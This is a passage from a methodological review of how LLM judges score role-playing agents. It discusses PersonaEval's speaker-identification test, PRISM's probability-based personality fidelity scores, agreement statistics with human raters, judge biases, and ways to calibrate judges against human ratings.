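Judges that know too little about a character are likely to score too generously. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a five-point knowledge scale on which a 5 means that nothing in the reply contradicts the character's background. A judge that doesn't know where Lestrade was won't notice if the reply gets this wrong, and may give it a 5.

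CoSER's deductions have the same weakness. Its judge compares a simulated group scene with the novel's version, lists the flaws and rates their severity. The list shows why a scene lost points, but flaws the judge overlooks don't lower the score. A bland reply also gives the judge few flaws to list. Longer scenes offer more chances for error, which is why Yi and colleagues added a bonus for speaking turns to their villain test.

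A pairwise choice doesn't show how good the winner is. Luz de Araujo and colleagues instruct the judge in their pairwise prompt not to call both replies good or both bad, so it picks a winner even when both are poor.

Checklists shift the problem to whoever writes the questions. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, had a language model write three to seven questions for each quality they measured. The judge answers each one and quotes a short passage as evidence. The score is

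score = 1 + 4 × (share of questions with a passing answer)

so a reply that passes three of five questions gets 3.4. If no question covers Lestrade's absence, the mistake goes unpunished.

### Picking the speaker in PersonaEval

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on questions with known answers. The judge reads a line from a named character, a reply from a speaker whose name is hidden, and profiles of the candidates. It then gives the probability that each candidate gave the reply. In one item, Harry Potter insists that Malfoy is up to something, and the hidden speaker replies that Harry is getting a bit obsessed. The candidates are Ron, Hermione, Ginny and Harry.

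The test has 28,565 items. Of these, 26,208 come from CoSER's 771 novels and 1,658 from the Chinese scripts in CharacterEval. The remaining 699 come from videos in which experts explain a subject to five audiences, from a child to a fellow expert. For these, the judge has to identify the audience. For the novel and script items, three embedding models each picked a wrong candidate whose profile resembled the right one's, to make the choice difficult.

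The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The human figures for each kind of material are calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | All | Novels | Chinese scripts | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.4 | 33.5 | 26.3 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 41.3 | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 45.4 | 34.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0 | 63.0 | 50.2 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
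| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 | 69.5 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| People, on 50 selected items | 90.8 | 93.0 | 60.0 | 87.5 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which served as judges in many role-play studies, score poorly on these deliberately hard items, where guessing among four candidates would give 25%. The researchers removed replies shorter than 25 tokens, then every item on which Qwen-max gave the right answer a probability above 50%. This cut a pool of more than 110,000 items to about a quarter.

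Qwen-max got 36.1% of the remaining items right. If it had found all the removed items easy, it would have scored about 83% on the original pool. The real figure was probably lower, because some items were removed only for being short. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 68.8% doesn't mean it would misidentify almost a third of speakers in ordinary dialogue. The researchers acknowledge that the filter also makes the test hardest for models that resemble Qwen-max.

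The human score comes from different items. Ten undergraduates and ten PhD students answered 50 questions, all drawn from cases where DeepSeek-R1 had been confidently wrong, so DeepSeek-R1 would score zero on them. The students scored 90.8%, which is good evidence that some questions a strong model gets wrong are easy for humans.

People might do worse on the whole test, although Zhou and colleagues expect them to do even better. When a line could plausibly come from either of two characters, a model should divide its probability between them. Such lines should be rarer among a model's confident errors, so the human sample probably contains more than its share of questions with a clear answer. The 22-point gap between people and Gemini therefore doesn't measure how much better people are. The sample also included only three questions from Chinese scripts, far too few for a comparison.

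In the published examples, the models miss clues about who is speaking. In one, Harry wonders in bracketed thoughts before his line why Ron doesn't understand, so he is clearly talking to Ron. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the one who replied because the reply sounded measured. In another, the speaker mentions "Mr. Weasley", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave Ron an 85% chance of being the speaker, although Ron would call his father "Dad".

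The items themselves have some faults. Zhou and colleagues describe their source material as human-authored, but the model that extracted CoSER's dialogue may have written the characters' thoughts. If so, a language model supplied the clue that makes the Ron question easy. One item from *A Storm of Swords* marks Tywin Lannister as the correct speaker, although the researchers' explanation identifies the speaker as Tyrion. The same item lists Tywin twice among the candidates, once as "Lord Tywin". People's high score on the novels suggests that few of the items they were given have the wrong answer marked as correct.

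### Is identifying the speaker a precondition for judging?

Zhou and colleagues argue that a judge can't credibly assess role-playing if it can't tell who is speaking. In most evaluations, however, the prompt names the speaker. A judge that confuses Ron with Ginny when the name is missing might still notice that a line labelled "Ron" contradicts his profile. A faithful line may also suit several characters, which can make it impossible to attribute.

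Success on PersonaEval doesn't guarantee good judgement either. A judge can rule out Ron because of how the speaker refers to Ron's father, without being able to tell whether the line sounds like Harry. PersonaEval therefore mainly tests whether a judge can find clues in the text. This skill matters, since a judge that overlooks a name may also overlook a contradiction, but it is only part of what a judge needs.

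The result applies most directly to Ditto, whose identity score is how often GPT-4-Turbo picks the right character from four, so a judge's failure to recognise the speaker lowers the agent's score. Its relevance to other evaluations is less clear, because PersonaEval did not test whether judges that do well on its task also agree better with people about the quality of a portrayal.

The published scores end with models from mid-2025, and today's strongest models would probably do much better. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 38.2% to 43.4% between its December 2024 and March 2025 versions. Training in step-by-step reasoning also seems to help, since QwQ-32B scored 54.0%, compared with 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B. Role-play training did not make models better judges. Two of ByteDance's Doubao models did worse after training on characters, and CoSER's 8-billion-parameter model could not produce usable answers.

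### Near misses and PRISM

*PersonaEval* tests recognition, whereas *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* tests whether judges notice when a reply doesn't match the personality profile. Its researchers started with replies written to express a high or low level of one Big Five trait. In the easier test, they kept the reply and replaced the profile with its opposite, such as low instead of high openness. In the harder test, either the profile or the reply belonged to a different trait.

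In one example, a friend congratulates Eesha, whose profile is high in agreeableness, on finishing her book. The faithful reply thanks him and praises his kindness. One near-miss reply, written for high extraversion, also thanks him, then offers to take him out for dinner and drinks.

The paper's method, PRISM, replaces the single score with three questions about the reply: what it tries to do, how it relates to the other person, and how it uses language. For each one, the judge chooses between three descriptions. A fits the profile, B is mixed or unclear, and C doesn't fit. PRISM does not use the choice itself. It takes the model's internal log-scores, s, for the three options and converts them into probabilities:

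P(A) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + e^(s_C))

The fidelity score is the average of the three values of P(A). If the log-scores for how Eesha relates to her friend are −1, −2 and −3, P(A) for that question is 0.67. If the other two questions give 0.50 and 0.80, the reply scores 0.66. A second reply with values of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.79 scores 0.63, though both replies might get a 4 on a five-point scale.

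The researchers compared PRISM with judges that gave an ordinary score from 1 to 5. A group counts as correct only if the faithful version scores higher than every alternative. A pair, made up of one faithful and one unfaithful version from the same group, counts as correct if the faithful version scores higher. AUC is the chance that a faithful version outscores an unfaithful one from any group. Ties count as half for both pairs and AUC. All figures in the table are percentages.

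| Judge | Opposites, groups | Near misses, groups | Near misses, pairs | Near misses, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, ordinary score | 55.2 | 3.9 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary score | 77.8 | 36.5 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary score | 97.0 | 44.6 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 with PRISM | 93.3 | 60.3 | 75.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 with PRISM | 97.6 | 68.2 | 80.9 | 76.0 |
| People, on 50 groups per test | 98.0 | 75.0 | 90.5 | 87.8 |

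An old open model with PRISM easily beats GPT-5.4 on near misses by the group measure, but GPT-5.4 has the higher AUC, and the two score similarly on pairs. Much of this conflict between measures comes from tied scores.

The effect is clearest for Llama 3.1. Each near-miss group has one faithful version and two alternatives, so a random ranking would get a third of the groups right. Llama got 3.9% right, although it beat chance on pairs. A tie earns half credit in the pair measure but makes the whole group wrong, so Llama must have given the faithful version the same score as an alternative in a large share of the groups.

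The published figures imply that GPT-5.4 would have got between 57.8% and 67.5% of the groups right if a coin toss had settled every tie. Ties therefore account for at least 13 of the 24 percentage points between GPT-5.4 and Qwen with PRISM, and possibly for almost all of them.

PRISM's finer scores are useful to a developer who needs a judge to separate two replies, but they don't show that Qwen understands personality better than GPT-5.4. Telling GPT-5.4 to consider the same three aspects while still scoring from 1 to 5 raised its result only from 44.6% to 46.6%. Qwen got 61% or 62% of the groups right when it used PRISM's probabilities for just one aspect. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how a single aspect is scored, and less of it from combining all three. The paper doesn't test a judge that gives one overall verdict scored by probability, which would show how much the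 three questions contribute.

GPT-5.4's higher AUC matters when researchers compare scores from different scenes. PRISM is better at ranking versions of one reply, but a PRISM score of 0.66 for Eesha may not mean the same as a 0.66 for someone else. PRISM also needs the model's internal probabilities, which commercial services may not provide.

Some near misses are also not clearly wrong. An agreeable person might well take a friend out to dinner, and the paper counts that reply as unfaithful only because the writer was asked to express extraversion. The human raters got 75% of the groups right, compared with 98% for opposites. They still did much better than GPT-5.4 on pairs, at 90.5% against 78.9%, so the judge misses some differences that people notice.

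### Why other studies report good agreement

Several studies found that their judges agreed well with people. The table shows their results for individual tasks, as kappas or as correlations (r).

| What the judge decides | Study | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply refuses a request | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | kappa 0.96 |
| Whether a reply reflects the assigned professional role | Ji and colleagues | kappa 0.77 to 0.83 |
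| How informative, logical, in-character and engaging a reply is | Zhang and colleagues | r 0.82 and 0.84 |
| Which of two replies better answers a question about the character | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | kappa 0.44 |
| Whether style stays consistent across a conversation | Ji and colleagues | kappa 0.06 to 0.51 |
| Which of two replies better handles a general task | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | kappa 0.12 |

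Much of the range comes from differences in how hard the items are to judge. A refusal usually contains an obvious phrase, and the judge's instructions list several examples, but a change in style has no such marker. In general tasks, two correct replies may be equally good, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. The same judge can look excellent or poor depending on the items, as GPT-5.4 did with opposites and near misses.

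In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues used Selene Mini, a small model trained for general evaluation, as the judge. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Selene Mini got 74.4% of opposites right but only 23.7% of near misses. That weakness doesn't undermine the main finding of *Persistent Personas?*, because a vampire character who starts to sound like an assistant is much easier to detect than a near miss. However, the human check was small, with one of the researchers rating 250 items, 50 for each kind of task. On general tasks, the judge and the researcher made the same choice 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The finding that characters improved at general tasks as conversations grew longer therefore depends on a judge that may be close to guessing on individual items.

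The judge and the researcher gave the same score to 64% of the lines rated for knowledge, style and staying in character, and scores within one point of each other to 94%. The 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because two raters picking at random from a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. Chance agreement would be higher if most replies deserved a 4 or a 5.

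### Reference material and averages

LLM judges also seem to agree with people more when both have something explicit to check a reply against. Ji and colleagues suggest this is one reason their judge and annotators agreed so well about the assigned role. The role gives both the same standard, whereas style has none.

The people and the judge, Qwen3.5-397B, also used the same checklists. The three annotators' overall kappas with the judge were 0.69, 0.60 and 0.70, compared with 0.62 between people, so the judge applied the questions about as consistently as people did. This agreement doesn't show that the questions cover what makes a portrayal good, because nobody compared the scores with judgements made without the checklists. The roles were also professions such as cardiologist or data scientist, so the judge didn't have to know anyone's life story.

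Two judges can agree on average scores while disagreeing about individual replies. Zhang and colleagues, who built the RoleMemo dataset, report that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed more than 99% of the time, but calculated this from average scores. For example, an agent with no memory averaged 3.65 for information from one judge and 3.68 from the other. If one judge rated two replies 5 and 3 and the other rated them 3 and 5, this method would give 100% agreement. It would also give about 89% agreement if it compared GPT-5.1's scores for the agent with no memory with its scores for the study's best system. The correlations with human ratings are much better evidence.

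Conversely, a judge may agree with people on most single items and still be unreliable about a small average difference. Ji and colleagues measured how much adding a professional role changed the accuracy of claims about the subject. People agreed well with Qwen, the original judge, on the individual questions (kappas of 0.69 to 0.80), but the effect changed direction when other judges rated the same 200 pairs of replies.

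| Effect of adding a role, on a five-point scale | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the subject | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Consistency on the task across turns | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| Complete and usable output | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |

The third effect is large enough that every judge found it. The first two depend on the judge, and Ji and colleagues sensibly treat them as specific to Qwen. Many comparisons between role-playing agents use only one judge and rest on differences as small as the first two.

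### Do judges prefer fluent or familiar replies?

A common criticism of LLM judges is that they reward fluent writing even when it is out of character. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* repeats this criticism, citing studies of language models in general. In its own tests, ordinary judges gave high scores to many near-miss replies, which fits the criticism but doesn't test it directly. The same sort of model wrote both the right and the wrong replies, so the wrong ones were no more fluent. The judges may instead have failed to tell the traits apart.

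In a direct test, a judge would choose between a rough reply that is faithful to the character and a polished one that isn't. The annotators for RoleRMBench faced a similar choice between original lines and model replies, and they sometimes preferred the more polished replies. People can share an LLM judge's bias toward polish, so the judge's agreement with them wouldn't reveal it.

Judges may also score writing from their own family of models higher. Ji and colleagues used other judges partly to check for this, because Qwen had scored its own replies. But Qwen had written the replies both with and without the role, so a general bias toward its own writing would have raised both scores and mostly cancelled out. The risk is greater when a judge compares agents from different families, as in most rankings.

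The effect of a judge's familiarity with a character is harder to assess. A judge that has learned about *Harry Potter* in training can detect errors about facts missing from the profile, but it can also rely on popular opinion about a character instead of the reply itself. PersonaEval gives judges detailed profiles to reduce the effect of differences in knowledge. This makes the comparison between judges fairer, but it doesn't stop a judge from using what it learned in training.

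### What improves a judge

Supplying facts is the simplest remedy. In *CHARACTERBENCH*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues asked a character from 17th-century England about computers, so that any knowledge of them would plainly be a mistake. To test facts about celebrities, they gave the agent only a short profile and took the questions from a longer one. Such preparation makes judging easier, but someone has to decide which facts matter for each character.

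Facts are also safer references than ideal answers. Whether Lestrade was at Baker Street has one correct answer, but he could admit his ignorance in many ways. A judge that compares his reply with one ideal answer may penalise a good reply for being different. For style or values, it would be better to give the judge several acceptable answers or describe what counts as a mistake.

Another option is to train a judge on human ratings, as CharacterBench does with CharacterJudge. Annotators scored replies from seven models on 11 dimensions, and CharacterJudge learned from part of these scores. CharacterBench reports that CharacterJudge's scores correlated better with human scores than GPT-4's did. Like CharacterRM, CharacterJudge had an advantage over GPT-4 because it had learned from the same annotators' ratings.

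A trained judge also reflects its developers' idea of a good character. On morality robustness, one of CharacterBench's dimensions, replies score high for upholding positive morality even when the profile describes an immoral person. Another dimension measures how well the character recognises and soothes the user's emotions. A faithful portrayal of Joffrey Baratheon should score badly on both, so CharacterJudge could be the wrong judge for villains even if it agreed perfectly with the annotators. Developers should therefore use only the dimensions that suit the character and leave out those that measure ordinary good behaviour.

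Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, but if they all fail on the same items, it is still right only 70% of the time. Asking one model repeatedly is therefore a poor substitute for using different models. In PersonaEval, combining three or five answers from the same judge made almost no difference, but showing it a few solved examples helped.

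An average across judges can also hide disagreement between them. In Ji and colleagues' test, the average effect for accuracy across four judges was −0.03, but two judges' scores showed a gain and the other two showed a loss. Reporting each judge's result separately would reveal such disagreements.

### Calibrating a judge with human ratings

Human ratings of a sample can show how often a judge is wrong and help to correct its scores. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the replies that people consider out of character and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The real share of bad replies is then

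real share = (flagged share − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10)

If the judge flags 30% of one agent's replies and 20% of another's, the real shares are about 29% and 14%. The real difference between the agents is therefore about 15 percentage points, compared with 10 in the judge's results.

This correction works only if the judge errs at the same rates with both agents. If the second agent writes so smoothly that the judge catches only 40% of its bad replies, its real share is 33%, which makes it the worse of the two. The human sample should therefore include replies from every agent in the comparison. Each quality also needs its own check, because a judge that detects refusals almost perfectly may be unable to judge style.

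At least two people should rate each item without knowing which agent wrote it. Their agreement shows how clear the question is. Ji and colleagues' annotators disagreed about style with one another as well as with the judge, so researchers would have to define a consistent style more precisely before a better judge could help. When raters agree but the judge gets the answer wrong, as with the 50 speakers in PersonaEval, the problem is more likely to be the judge.
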